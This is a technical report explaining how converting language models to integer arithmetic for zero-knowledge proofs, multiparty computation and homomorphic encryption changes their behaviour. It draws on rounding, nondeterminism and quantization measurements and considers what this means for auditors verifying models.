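# The fidelity gap between cryptographically evaluated neural networks and their floating-point originals

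## What cryptographic evaluation does to a neural network

Cryptographic evaluation of a neural network means running it, or proving that someone ran it correctly, inside a protocol that keeps part of the data secret. It lets a developer answer questions about a model without handing over the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. These protocols compute with integers, but developers train and benchmark their networks in floating-point arithmetic, the computer's version of scientific notation, so engineers have to rewrite a network before a protocol can handle it. The rewritten network computes a similar but not identical function, and the fidelity gap is the difference in behavior between it and the original.

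Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a secret chatbot model refuses to help with a chemical weapon. The auditor sends the request, and the developer returns a refusal with a cryptographic proof, which the auditor verifies. The auditor can now be almost certain that a particular function with a particular set of weights produced that refusal. That function, however, is an integer version of the model that engineers derived for the proof, while users talk to the floating-point version. The floating-point version may refuse too, but the only reason to think so is that it resembles the integer version.

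*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for language models of about 32 billion parameters and states that the proof concerns an integer function. The checkpoint (the saved floating-point weights) from which that function derives "plays no role in it". Sable's proofs do not hide the weights, which limits the system to open models. FlashProve, the subject of Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), does hide them, and by Solberg's account it also proves an integer function. In this report, the circuit function is the function that a protocol evaluates or proves, and the original model is the floating-point network as its developer trained and benchmarked it.

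### Examining a model without seeing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that the result of a computation is correct without revealing the secret inputs. For a neural network, the claim is that y = F(W, x), where F is the function the network computes, W its hidden weights, x the input and y the output. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) presents the first compact proof of this kind for an image classifier of realistic size. The proof is far shorter than the computation, and anyone can check it later without the prover's help and without rerunning the network. Such proofs can also certify facts about a model as a whole. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer proves the value of a stated objective, such as a loss function, for the hidden weights on given evaluation texts.

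Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input private. An auditor with confidential test prompts and a developer with confidential weights could run the model together, and the auditor would learn nothing about the model except its answers. Many protocols rest on secret sharing. To share the number 7 modulo 97, the developer picks a random number, such as 90, keeps it, and sends the auditor 14, because 90 + 14 = 104 leaves remainder 7 on division by 97. Neither number alone reveals anything about the 7. The parties can add shared numbers separately but must exchange messages to multiply them, so both have to stay online. The less demanding protocols also assume that everyone follows the rules. When Kang and colleagues surveyed the field, protection against a party that cheats required up to 550 gigabytes of communication per example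 on toy datasets.

With homomorphic encryption, a server computes directly on encrypted data. The auditor encrypts a prompt, the developer's server runs the network on the ciphertext, and only the auditor can decrypt the answer. Each operation adds a little noise to the ciphertext, and too much noise makes decryption fail. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that designers either cap the number of consecutive operations in advance or refresh the ciphertext along the way, using a computationally intensive procedure called bootstrapping. The encryption hides the prompt but provides no evidence of which model ran. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) points out that with either homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation, a provider could swap in a cheaper model, and a third party would have nothing to check.

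An auditor could learn little from a proof if the developer could choose new weights for every input. A commitment, which is a short cryptographic value that fixes data without revealing it, prevents this. Developers often build one from hashes, which are fingerprints that change unpredictably when the data changes at all. The developer hashes the weights piece by piece, hashes the results together in pairs until a single value remains, and publishes that value. In Wang's protocol, the auditor then supplies an input, receives an output with a proof, and accepts only if the proof fits the published commitment. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, participants gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, since an auditor could then tell whether outside evaluations still apply to it. However, the developer normally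 commits to the integer weights that the proof system uses. The commitment keeps the circuit function the same from one proof to the next, but on its own it establishes no link to the floating-point file.

### Why the arithmetic has to change

Most proof systems work in a finite field. The simplest finite fields consist of the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with addition and multiplication that wrap around at p. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 = 13. Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption often use rings instead, such as the integers modulo 2⁶⁴ or polynomials with integer coefficients. A ring has the same two operations, but some of its nonzero elements may lack a multiplicative inverse.

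The security arguments depend on arithmetic in a finite ring or field. Secret sharing works because adding a uniformly random element of a finite ring to a secret gives a result that is itself uniformly random. Real numbers have no such uniform distribution, and floating-point rounding would corrupt the recovered secret. Proofs rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree n over a field agree on at most n points. A verifier who compares them at a random point from a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, such as the one from which Solberg draws these challenges, will almost surely notice a difference. A homomorphic scheme is useful only because sums and products of ciphertexts decrypt to the sums and products of the messages, which follows from the algebra of the ring.

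Addition and multiplication therefore take little or no extra computation, but almost all other operations take more. A field has division, but it differs from ordinary division. Modulo 97, 7 divided by 2 is 52, because 2 × 52 = 104, which wraps around to 7. That is algebraically correct but useless for computing an average. Numbers that wrap around also have no natural order, so neither comparison nor rounding is a basic operation.

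Proof systems can partly avoid this problem because the prover can compute an answer by any means and then prove only that it is correct. To divide a by b, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and proves that a = bq + r and that r lies between 0 and b − 1. The equation uses native operations, but the bounds on r need an extra check, typically by splitting r into bits or using a lookup table, which is a fixed list of permitted values or input-output pairs. Homomorphic encryption does not allow this method, because the server would have to produce the quotient from data it cannot read.

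The size of the field also affects the model's behavior. Early systems used primes of about 256 bits, large enough for any number that arises in a network, while newer ones often use 31-bit primes because ordinary processors handle them fast. Solberg calculates that a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹, and that the denominator of a softmax (a function explained below) over 2²⁰ text positions can reach 2³⁰, against a prime just under 2³¹. If a sum wrapped around unnoticed, a dishonest prover could satisfy the equations with a wrong computation. Designers therefore either keep the integers small, which makes rounding coarser, or use several field elements for each number.

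### What floating-point numbers are, and what they cost to imitate

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its magnitude, and a mantissa that holds its digits. An ordinary (normalized) number has the value ±1.m × 2ᵉ, where m is the mantissa bits and e is the exponent. FP32, the traditional 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. BF16, in which developers commonly train and distribute language models, keeps the 8 exponent bits but has only 7 mantissa bits, so it covers nearly the same range with only two or three significant decimal digits. FP8 has two common layouts, one with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits and the other with 5 and 2. The gaps between neighboring floating-point numbers widen as the numbers grow in magnitude. Fixed-point numbers are integer multiples of one fixed scale, such as 1/256, so they are evenly spaced.

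*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) gives the standard definition of a floating-point operation, which is to take the exact result and round it to the nearest representable number. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the result. Between 256 and 512, for example, BF16 can represent only even numbers. If each step is rounded to BF16, with ties going to the even mantissa, 256 + 1 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 258. Graphics processors sum thousands of terms in an order that depends on the software routine and on how many requests the processor handles at once. For this reason, Solberg argues that floating-point inference is not a function of its inputs in the sense a proof requires. Anyone who wanted to prove the original model would first have to specify which of the many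 possible rounding orders the proof covers.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation floating-point arithmetic requires. To add two floating-point numbers, a circuit must compare the exponents, shift one mantissa to align the digits, add, shift again to restore the standard form, and round. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) identifies the alignment step as the crucial difference from fixed-point addition, in which each bit of the sum depends only on the two input bits in the same position and a carry. In a finite field, these comparisons and shifts require additional constraints, and a network performs billions of additions.

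*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) compares the time needed to prove a layer's matrix products using integers and using emulated floating-point numbers. The test covered the seven weight matrices in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 48 such layers. For a single token (a word or fragment of a word), the proofs took 95 seconds with 16-bit integers. With emulated floating-point numbers they would take an estimated 33.9 hours, nearly 1,300 times as long, and the whole model would need about 67 days. The floating-point estimate is extrapolated from eight output columns per matrix and reflects one particular circuit design, so a better design could lower it. The difference explains why builders of these systems turned to integers.

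### One transformer layer, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of similar layers that pass along a list of numbers, or vector, for each token of the text. In most recent models a layer begins by normalizing each vector x of length d, which keeps its entries in a steady range. Older models use LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x)ⱼ = γⱼ (xⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βⱼ

Here μ is the mean of the entries, σ² is their variance (the average of the squared distances from μ), γ and β are learned weights, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many newer models use the simpler RMSNorm:

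RMSNorm(x)ⱼ = γⱼ xⱼ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

The sums and squares are native to the cryptography. The square root and the division are foreign to it, and engineers must rewrite them.

Next the layer multiplies the vector by three weight matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. A matrix product consists of sums of products, which use only the addition and multiplication that a field or ring provides. Proof systems check it with a technique called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of random challenges (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). The circuit still has to adjust the results, because multiplying two fixed-point numbers with scale 1/256 gives a number with scale 1/65,536. It rescales and rounds that number before the next step, which is called requantization.

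The attention step then lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The layer multiplies its query with their keys to get a score for each position, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √h) V, where softmax(z)ⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The number h is the length of a query. Both matrix products are native, and engineers can fold the fixed division by √h into the weights. The softmax needs rewriting because it contains an exponential and a division by a sum that changes with every input. Practical implementations also subtract the largest score first to keep the exponentials from overflowing, and the comparisons used to find that score need rewriting too.

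After another matrix product, the layer adds the result to the vector it started from, normalizes again, and applies a feed-forward network: matrix products with a curved function between them. The usual choices for that function are

GELU(x) = x Φ(x) and SiLU(x) = x / (1 + exp(−x))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below x. Neither is a polynomial, so no finite sequence of additions and multiplications computes it exactly on the real numbers. Engineers substitute a polynomial that stays close to the curve over some range, or a lookup table.

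After the last layer, a final normalization and matrix product give a score for every token in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding compares the scores and picks the token with the highest one. Sampling turns the scores into probabilities with another softmax and draws a token at random, so a proof of the complete reply must also cover the source of the randomness.

Older image classifiers were easier to convert than transformers. Kang and colleagues left softmax out of their proof because their network used it only once, at the end, and the raw scores already determined the ranking. They also merged the network's batch normalization into neighboring weights, which was possible because batch normalization uses fixed constants after training. A transformer computes a softmax in every attention layer, and its normalization depends on the input, so neither step can be left out.

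Li and colleagues' definition of private inference requires a protocol's output to equal M(x), the correct result of the model M. Once engineers have replaced GELU with a polynomial, a protocol can meet that requirement only for the rewritten network, so the fidelity gap can be wide even when the cryptography is flawless.

The circuit function does not always choose the same token as the original model. Solberg found that, on encyclopedia text, a converted 32-billion-parameter model and its BF16 original ranked a different token first at about one position in seven. A changed choice can also affect the rest of the output, since every later token depends on the ones before it. An average rate of disagreement cannot show whether something an auditor establishes about one model, such as a refusal, a benchmark score or a mathematical guarantee, holds for the other, because the models may agree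 or disagree on the particular dangerous request the auditor cares about.

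## Which two models are being compared

A commercial language model often exists as three functions: the original model, the circuit function, and the served model, which answers users. The served model may differ from the other two because many providers compress a model to 8 or 4 bits before deploying it.

The fidelity gap between the circuit function and the original model comes from the rewriting that the cryptography requires. The served model differs from the original because it is compressed to save money, whether or not anyone uses cryptography. Any difference between the circuit function and the served model limits what a proof can establish about the answers users receive. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that if the served model produces one token and the circuit function another, an honest provider has no valid proof for the reply it sent.

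### One set of weights, three functions

A toy model scores each of two replies by adding two weights, then gives the reply with the higher score. The weights are 24 and 24 for "refuse" and 27 and 20 for "comply". In this example, the circuit function rounds each weight to a multiple of 5, and the served model rounds each weight to a multiple of 10.

| Function | Score for "refuse" | Score for "comply" | Reply |
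|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24 + 24 = 48 | 27 + 20 = 47 | refuse |
| Circuit function | 25 + 25 = 50 | 25 + 20 = 45 | refuse |
| Served model | 20 + 20 = 40 | 30 + 20 = 50 | comply |

After verifying a proof of the circuit function, an auditor correctly concludes that the function refuses. The original model also refuses, by a smaller margin, but the served model complies.

The weights alone do not determine the function that the circuit computes. Yoon and colleagues define a conversion procedure that turns a model M into a quantized model M_Q, and their definition includes the number formats, scaling rules, lookup tables and public constants. Two teams that convert the same checkpoint with different lookup tables for the exponential get circuits that compute different functions. Solberg therefore has the verifier check two published values: a commitment to the weights and a single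 hash of all the other constants.

Yoon and colleagues then define the fidelity error as an average over inputs x from a distribution D:

δ = E[d(M(x), M_Q(x))], with x drawn from D

Here d is any measure of how far apart two outputs are, such as 0 when the models choose the same token and 1 when they do not. The formula treats M(x) as a single value, which is correct if M computes with exact real numbers. In practice, people run floating-point versions of M, which can give several values for the same x.

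### Why a floating-point model is more than one function

As the sum of 256, 1 and 1 showed, floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). A more precise format makes such differences rarer but does not remove them. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. BF16 numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. In that format, the total is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first and 1 otherwise, while FP32 gives the same total both times. But FP32 also gives two different results for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

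In a language model, the order of additions depends on the kernel, the low-level routine that a graphics processor (GPU) runs for each operation. Kernels split long sums among many processor cores and then combine the partial results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that repeating one matrix product 1,000 times gave exactly the same bits each time. It uses this result to reject the common explanation that language models' outputs vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

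The main cause, according to Thinking Machines Lab, is that kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

Changing the hardware has a similar effect. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that software libraries choose different kernels for different GPUs. Tensor cores, the GPU's specialized matrix units, also handle intermediate sums in undocumented ways that vary between hardware generations.

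These rounding differences are small, and they change the text only where the two best tokens nearly tie. Cooper and colleagues measured how often that happens in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They express the margin between the two highest scores in nats, a logarithmic unit. A margin of 0.1 nats makes the top token about 10% more likely than the runner-up. Moving a BF16 model to a different type of GPU shifted the margin by a median of 0.063 nats, and about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1. For small margins, the share of positions below a given value is roughly proportional to that value, so cutting the numerical error to a tenth cuts the number of changed tokens to about a tenth, but only exact agreement removes them all.

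These figures imply that changing the GPU alters the chosen token at roughly 0.2 to 0.5% of positions. At 0.3%, a 300-token reply has about a 60% chance of containing at least one changed token, after which the two texts may diverge.

### How much repeated runs differ, and what it costs to stop it

Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where a model always picks its top-scoring token. The model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

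Cooper and colleagues ran their three models on four benchmarks and three types of GPU. The text differed between at least two GPU types for 31 to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. On a single GPU, where only the makeup of the batches varied, the text differed in 6 to 25% of comparisons for ten of the twelve model-benchmark combinations and in none for the other two.

Different wording often leads to the same final answer, so benchmark scores usually vary less than the wording does. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With BF16, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, but only 1.04 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the test's small size explains part of the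 larger figure. The AIME variation disappeared with FP32 arithmetic.

Engineers can remove the dependence on batch size by making every kernel add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it handles. With such batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's replies were identical. But these kernels are slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% after further engineering, and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

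Batch-invariant kernels do not ensure that two types of GPU produce the same results. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores weights in BF16 but computes in FP32. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, it cut divergence between GPUs to about half a percent of problems or less. Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of addition in the matrix products with the weights, which account for most of the computation. Those products were bit-exact (identical in every bit) on all three GPU types, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. On one benchmark, the token still changed at one of 381,426 positions, because ReproFuse does not control the attention kernel.

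"The original model" is a family of functions that share weights but differ in rounding. A developer who fixes the kernels and the hardware gets a single function, but another developer could fix them differently and get a different, equally valid version of the checkpoint.

### Two yardsticks for the gap

The variation within this family is a natural baseline for judging the fidelity gap. People don't discard a model's benchmark results because the provider moved it to a different type of GPU. If a circuit function differs from the original by no more than two runs of the original differ from each other, the benchmark results apply to it about as well as they apply to either run.

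Given the same preceding text, Solberg's integer model and its BF16 original choose different tokens at 13.7% of positions, compared with an estimated 0.2 to 0.5% for a change of GPU. The ratio is rough because the models and texts differ, but the integer model is clearly outside the range of ordinary numerical variation. The 13.7% should not be compared with the 31 to 100% of problems with diverging text, because that figure counts whole replies, and a single changed token is enough to make a reply diverge.

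Both sides also need the same prompts, which is easy to get wrong. One model tested by Cooper and colleagues has a prompt template that inserts the current date, so test runs that continued past midnight used different prompts and diverged by up to 37.6% for reasons unrelated to the hardware.

A fair comparison should check where the disagreements occur as well as how many there are, because even at equal rates they may follow different patterns. Ordinary numerical variation mostly affects near-ties and changes with the batch and the hardware. A circuit function makes the same rounding error every time it evaluates the same prompt, and it could shift the outputs for a whole class of prompts, such as very long ones, in one direction.

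Comparing the integer model with the compressed version that a provider already serves is a more lenient test. Ferrara (2026) writes in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that almost every widely used language model is quantized. Solberg's integer model disagreed with BF16 at 13.7% of positions. On the same text, an FP8 version of the same checkpoint disagreed at 4.5% and an 8-bit integer version at 6.1%. The integer model therefore changes two to three times as many tokens as compression that providers already use.

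Matching a compressed model would show that the circuit function departs from the original no more than compressed models used in industry do. That departure could still be unsafe, because developers rarely repeat their safety evaluations after compression, as Ferrara notes. The comparison should also name the exact build rather than use a label such as "4-bit", because precision labels understated the actual compression by a factor of 3 to 14 in the builds Ferrara examined.

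If the served model is compressed, an auditor who wants to know what users receive needs to compare it directly with the integer model. Comparing each with the original is not enough, because the FP8 version and the integer model might depart from BF16 at mostly the same positions or at entirely different ones. Their disagreement rates with BF16, 4.5% and 13.7%, imply only that they disagree with each other at between 9.2% and 18.2% of positions.

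Run-to-run variation is the right baseline for judging whether the original model's published scores apply to the circuit function. The compressed version is a better baseline for judging whether the cryptography changes the model more than ordinary deployment does.

### Hard cases for the definitions

If a developer releases a model only in 4-bit form, the 4-bit network is the original model, even if the developer trained it at higher precision, because the published scores are for that network. There is still a fidelity gap because, although a circuit can store 4-bit weights exactly, ordinary software usually multiplies them by floating-point activations (the intermediate values inside the network), and the circuit has to replace that arithmetic.

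According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve proves Llama 4 Maverick from a third-party 4-bit release, and the proved model's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. These figures combine the effects of the third party's compression and Anthropic's conversion to integers. Only a comparison with the 4-bit release would isolate the effect of the conversion.

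Retraining a network to suit the cryptography, for example after replacing GELU with a polynomial, creates a second floating-point model with new weights. The circuit function may match the retrained network almost perfectly and still behave quite differently from the network the developer started with. The retrained network counts as the original if the developer benchmarks and serves it, but if users still use the old network, the circuit function has to be compared with that network, however closely it matches the retrained one.

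At a positive temperature, a model draws its tokens at random, so even two runs of the same function can differ. Suppose the original refuses a request with probability 0.60 and the circuit function with probability 0.58, and both comply otherwise. With separate random draws, they give different replies about 48% of the time, but so do two runs of the original, so the comparison doesn't reveal the gap between the models. If both models instead use the same random number between 0 and 1, and each refuses when it falls below its own probability of refusal, they differ only when the number falls between 0.58 and 0.60, which happens 2% of the time.

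A sampling seed, a number that determines all the random draws, makes this kind of comparison possible. LMSYS's sampler always returns the same token for the same scores and seed. Solberg's proofs cover the sampling step, with a seed that depends partly on a random value from the client. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the sampling, and that reproducible arithmetic requires deterministic kernels and batch-invariant serving.

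Sampling can also expose differences that a comparison of top tokens misses. Solberg's integer sampler never picks a token whose probability is below about 1/8,000 of the top token's, while an unrestricted sampler occasionally would. An auditor looking for very rare harmful outputs could fail to find them in the circuit function for that reason alone.

### Substitution and unrepresentative tests

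The fidelity gap exists even when everyone is honest and the conversion is public. It is separate from silent substitution, in which a provider secretly runs something other than what it advertised. Song lists several ways a provider can save money through substitution, including using a smaller model at busy times, skipping layers, shortening the context and returning a cached answer to a similar request. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for undisclosed changes to the model, prompt or precision. A verifier who has the weights recomputes some of the model's internal values and accepts small deviations, because honest providers use different GPUs and kernels.

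An FP8 version of a model is the served model if the provider announces it, but a substitution if the provider sells it as BF16. A proof tied to committed weights would expose the substitution if it covered the reply the user received, but it would not narrow the gap between the circuit function and the original model.

An audit's test questions can also make it misleading, even if the circuit function and the served model are bit-exact copies. Ferrara's compressed models still refused harmful requests and chose unbiased answers on multiple-choice tests, yet about a quarter of their answers to open-ended questions contained stereotypes. An auditor who used only the short tests would have missed these stereotypes at any precision. The fidelity error also depends on the choice of data, since encyclopedia articles, for instance, contain hardly any requests for chemical weapons.

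## Rounding error from fixed-point and integer arithmetic

Converting a network to integers changes it even if it has no softmax or GELU, because integer arithmetic requires rounding its weights and most of its intermediate values. Each rounding error is tiny, but a large model uses billions of rounded numbers to produce each token.

### Encoding real numbers as integers

Fixed-point encoding multiplies a number by the scale and rounds to the nearest integer. At scale 256, 0.3 becomes 77 (from 76.8) and 0.7 becomes 179 (from 179.2). Each encoding is off by at most half a step, or 1/512. The product of the two integers is 13,783 at scale 65,536, which represents 0.2103. Requantization returns the product to scale 256 by dividing 13,783 by 256 and rounding the result, 53.84, to 54. This represents 54/256, or 0.2109, while the exact product is 0.21. A third of the error comes from rounding the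 inputs and the rest from requantization. A circuit that rounds down, as Kang and colleagues' does, would return 53/256, or 0.2070, with an error about three times as large.

A finite field of integers modulo a prime p has no negative numbers, so by convention the upper part of its range represents them, and p − 10 means −10. *Bionetta* (2025), a technical report on a proof system for neural networks, multiplies 0.2 by −0.3 at scale 32, modulo 9,967. The scaled inputs round to 6 and −10, and the circuit stores −10 as 9,957. The product modulo 9,967 is 9,907, which means −60. Dividing by 32², or 1,024, gives −0.0586, while the exact answer is −0.06.

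Affine quantization fits the encoding to the data by using a step s and an integer zero point z chosen for each array of numbers. The integer q then represents (q − z) · s. If a layer's outputs lie between −1 and 3 and the 8-bit codes run from 0 to 255, the step is 4/255 and the zero point is 64, so the code 64 represents exactly 0. A symmetric scheme without a zero point would have to cover −3 to 3, which would leave a third of its codes unused.

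A circuit cannot multiply by the step s, because s is a real number. Kang and colleagues replace s with a ratio of integers a/b. The circuit multiplies by a, divides by b, and clips the result to between 0 and 255. They kept a and b small, which reduced accuracy slightly but made the proofs much faster. Making every step a power of two instead turns the division into a bit shift, but rounding a step up to the next power of two can make it almost twice as coarse.

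Without requantization, the scale grows with every multiplication until the numbers no longer fit in the field. According to *Bionetta*, the converter keras2circom has this problem, so its scaling factor in a network with ℓ layers cannot exceed about 10^(76/ℓ), which is only about 340 for 30 layers. Most systems avoid this by rescaling after every multiplication. *TruncFormer* (2024) instead calculates in advance how large each result could become and rescales only where the next result might not fit. Each rescaling discards digits, so where a circuit rescales also affects its results.

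### How errors add up

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of dot products, sums of n products of an activation xᵢ and a weight wᵢ. Let Δ be the step, 1/256 in the example above. The encoded values are xᵢ + eᵢ and wᵢ + fᵢ, where the rounding errors eᵢ and fᵢ are at most Δ/2 in size. Multiplying out and subtracting the exact dot product leaves

error = Σ (xᵢfᵢ + wᵢeᵢ + eᵢfᵢ)

If no activation exceeds X in size and no weight exceeds W, then

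|error| ≤ n (XΔ/2 + WΔ/2 + Δ²/4) + Δ/2

The final Δ/2 comes from requantizing the sum once, at the end. Requantizing every product separately would replace it with nΔ/2.

For n = 4,096, X = W = 1 and Δ = 1/256, the bound is about 16. Reaching it would require every rounding error to push in the same direction. If the numbers are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.06. The dot product itself would typically be about 21, so the relative error is around 0.3%. The typical error grows with the square root of n, while the bound grows with n, so a guarantee for all inputs has to allow for a far larger error than a benchmark would suggest.

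Integer sums are exact as long as nothing overflows, so the order of additions does not affect the result. This eliminates the run-to-run variation that batch size and hardware cause in floating-point models.

Errors from one layer enter the next. If a layer can magnify a difference in its input by up to a factor L and adds a new error ε, the error after it is at most L times the error before it, plus ε. In a plain stack of 30 layers with L = 1.5, an error in the first layer's input could grow nearly 200,000-fold. Transformer layers have residual connections, which add a layer's result f(h) to its input h, giving h + f(h). An error in h passes through the addition unchanged, and f contributes a further error that depends on how sensitive it is to h. If f is not very sensitive, the errors of successive layers add up instead of multiplying.

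Wang measured how error grows as lookup tables replace the nonlinear functions in more layers of a 12-layer transformer. The error rose from 0.00005 with one layer approximated to 0.00014 with all 12, a factor of 2.8. Wang credits the residual connections with absorbing the errors, but adding independent errors would give a similar factor, the square root of 12, or about 3.5. The model was also small, and its tables were finely spaced. With coarser tables in larger models, Yoon and colleagues found that errors compounded until the output was useless. They store the residual path in 24 bits even when they cut other activations to 8, which makes sense because a rounding error on that path reaches every later layer.

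Activations with unusually large values, called outliers, make rounding coarser for all the numbers that share their scale. With b-bit signed integers, the usual step is

s = max|X| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

so the largest value alone determines it. Suppose a layer's activations all lie between −1 and 1 except for one that equals 100. With 8 bits, the outlier raises the step from 0.008 to 0.79, and every activation smaller than 0.39 in size becomes zero. With 16 bits, the step would still be only 0.003. In Yoon and colleagues' test on matrix products from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the relative error was 68% with 8-bit numbers, 1.2% with 12 and 0.07% with 16. Engineers can also clip the outliers, which keeps the step fine for ordinary values but makes the clipped ones badly wrong.

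### Overflow and wraparound

An equation can hold modulo a prime but be false for ordinary integers, and requantization shows how a dishonest prover could exploit this. To round 13,783/256 to the nearest integer, a circuit can add 128 and require that

13,911 = 256q + r, with r between 0 and 255

The correct solution is q = 54 and r = 87. But modulo the prime 2³¹ − 1, every r from 0 to 255 has some q that satisfies the equation. The prover could therefore feed any of 255 false values of q, all above 8 million, into the next layer.

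The circuit can rule these out by also checking that q is below 4 million. Both sides of the equation then lie between 0 and p − 1, so they can be equal modulo p only if they are equal. Range checks can also detect negative numbers where none are allowed. In one of Yoon and colleagues' protocols, the prover has to show that a secret list is in descending order, so the circuit checks that each entry minus the next is below 2²⁴. If an entry is smaller than the next, the difference is negative, wraps around to a number close to p, and fails the check.

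The sums must also stay within range. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), a system that checks computations outsourced from secure hardware, works modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3. With 8 fractional bits, every value in its image classifiers stayed within range, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. A range that was sufficient for test images could still be too small for an unusual input. A worst-case calculation like *TruncFormer*'s covers every input but usually requires a larger field or lower precision. If a value leaves its range in a circuit with range checks, no valid proof can be produced, so the failure is visible. In multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption without such checks, the number wraps around silently and the computation continues with a wrong value.

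### Static and dynamic scales

An engineer can inspect the weights before choosing their scales, but activations depend on the prompt. A dynamic scheme computes each activation scale from the values that occur, while a static scheme fixes the scales in advance. To set static scales, Yoon and colleagues ran eight passages of encyclopedia text through each model, recorded the largest value at each point in the network, and used those ranges for all later inputs.

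Static scales suit proof systems because the circuit must be built before the input is known. Yoon and colleagues call a conversion "statically compilable" if its operations, constants and tables are the same for every input. A static scale is a public constant, whereas a dynamic scale would require the prover to show that a claimed maximum is one of the entries and that no other entry exceeds it, and then to prove divisions by a number that changes with each prompt.

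Static scales are less accurate because one range has to cover every input. If the calibration text contained an outlier, rounding stays coarse even for prompts without one. If a prompt produces a larger value than the calibration text did, the circuit clips it. With 12-bit numbers and static scales, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 17.30 on web text, against 9.12 for the original model. With dynamic scales it was 9.13. Unfamiliar text explains little of the difference, since the figures were 10.30 and 5.96 on encyclopedia text, the kind used for calibration. The dynamic version also gave each token its own scale, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from adapting to the input and how much from using more scales.

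Llama was the extreme case. For Qwen2.5-14B on web text, perplexity was 11.10 with static scales and 10.81 with dynamic scales. With 16-bit numbers, every variant that Yoon and colleagues tested stayed within about 1.2% of the original perplexity, so extra bits can make up for static scales if the products still fit in the field. These figures are averages over ordinary text. An auditor's adversarial prompts may look nothing like the calibration passages, so clipping could affect them much more.

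### Rounding in proofs and in multiparty computation

Anyone who has an integer network's weights can run it without cryptography. A proof system can reproduce this plaintext network bit for bit, because the rounding rule is part of what the prover proves. Developers can therefore measure the circuit function's behavior on ordinary hardware without making any proofs, but they need to run real integer arithmetic or check their simulation carefully. Yoon and colleagues simulated integer matrix products with floating-point ones. The results matched exactly with FP32, power-of-two steps and 8-bit or 12-bit numbers, but differed by about 0.2% with BF16.

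Rounding is harder in multiparty computation because no party sees the number to be rounded. In the method with the least overhead, which Mohassel and Zhang introduced in 2017, each party divides its own share and drops the remainder. *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an 8-bit example of how this can go wrong. The secret is 75, and the parties compute modulo 256 and want to divide it by 16, which should give 4 after rounding down. One party holds 75 + R and the other holds −R, where R is a random mask.

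- If R is 170, the first party holds 245 and gets 15, and the second party's share becomes −10. The result is 5, one too high.
- If R is 224, the first party's 299 wraps around to 43, which gives 2, and the second party's share becomes −14. The result is −12.

The off-by-one error is fairly harmless. In a large ring, the method would return 5 for about 11/16 of the masks and 4 for the rest, which averages 75/16, the exact quotient. The second error can ruin a computation. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) gives an upper bound of 2^(k+1−ℓ) on its probability for values below 2ᵏ in an ℓ-bit ring. For 40-bit values in a 64-bit ring, that bound is about one in 8 million.

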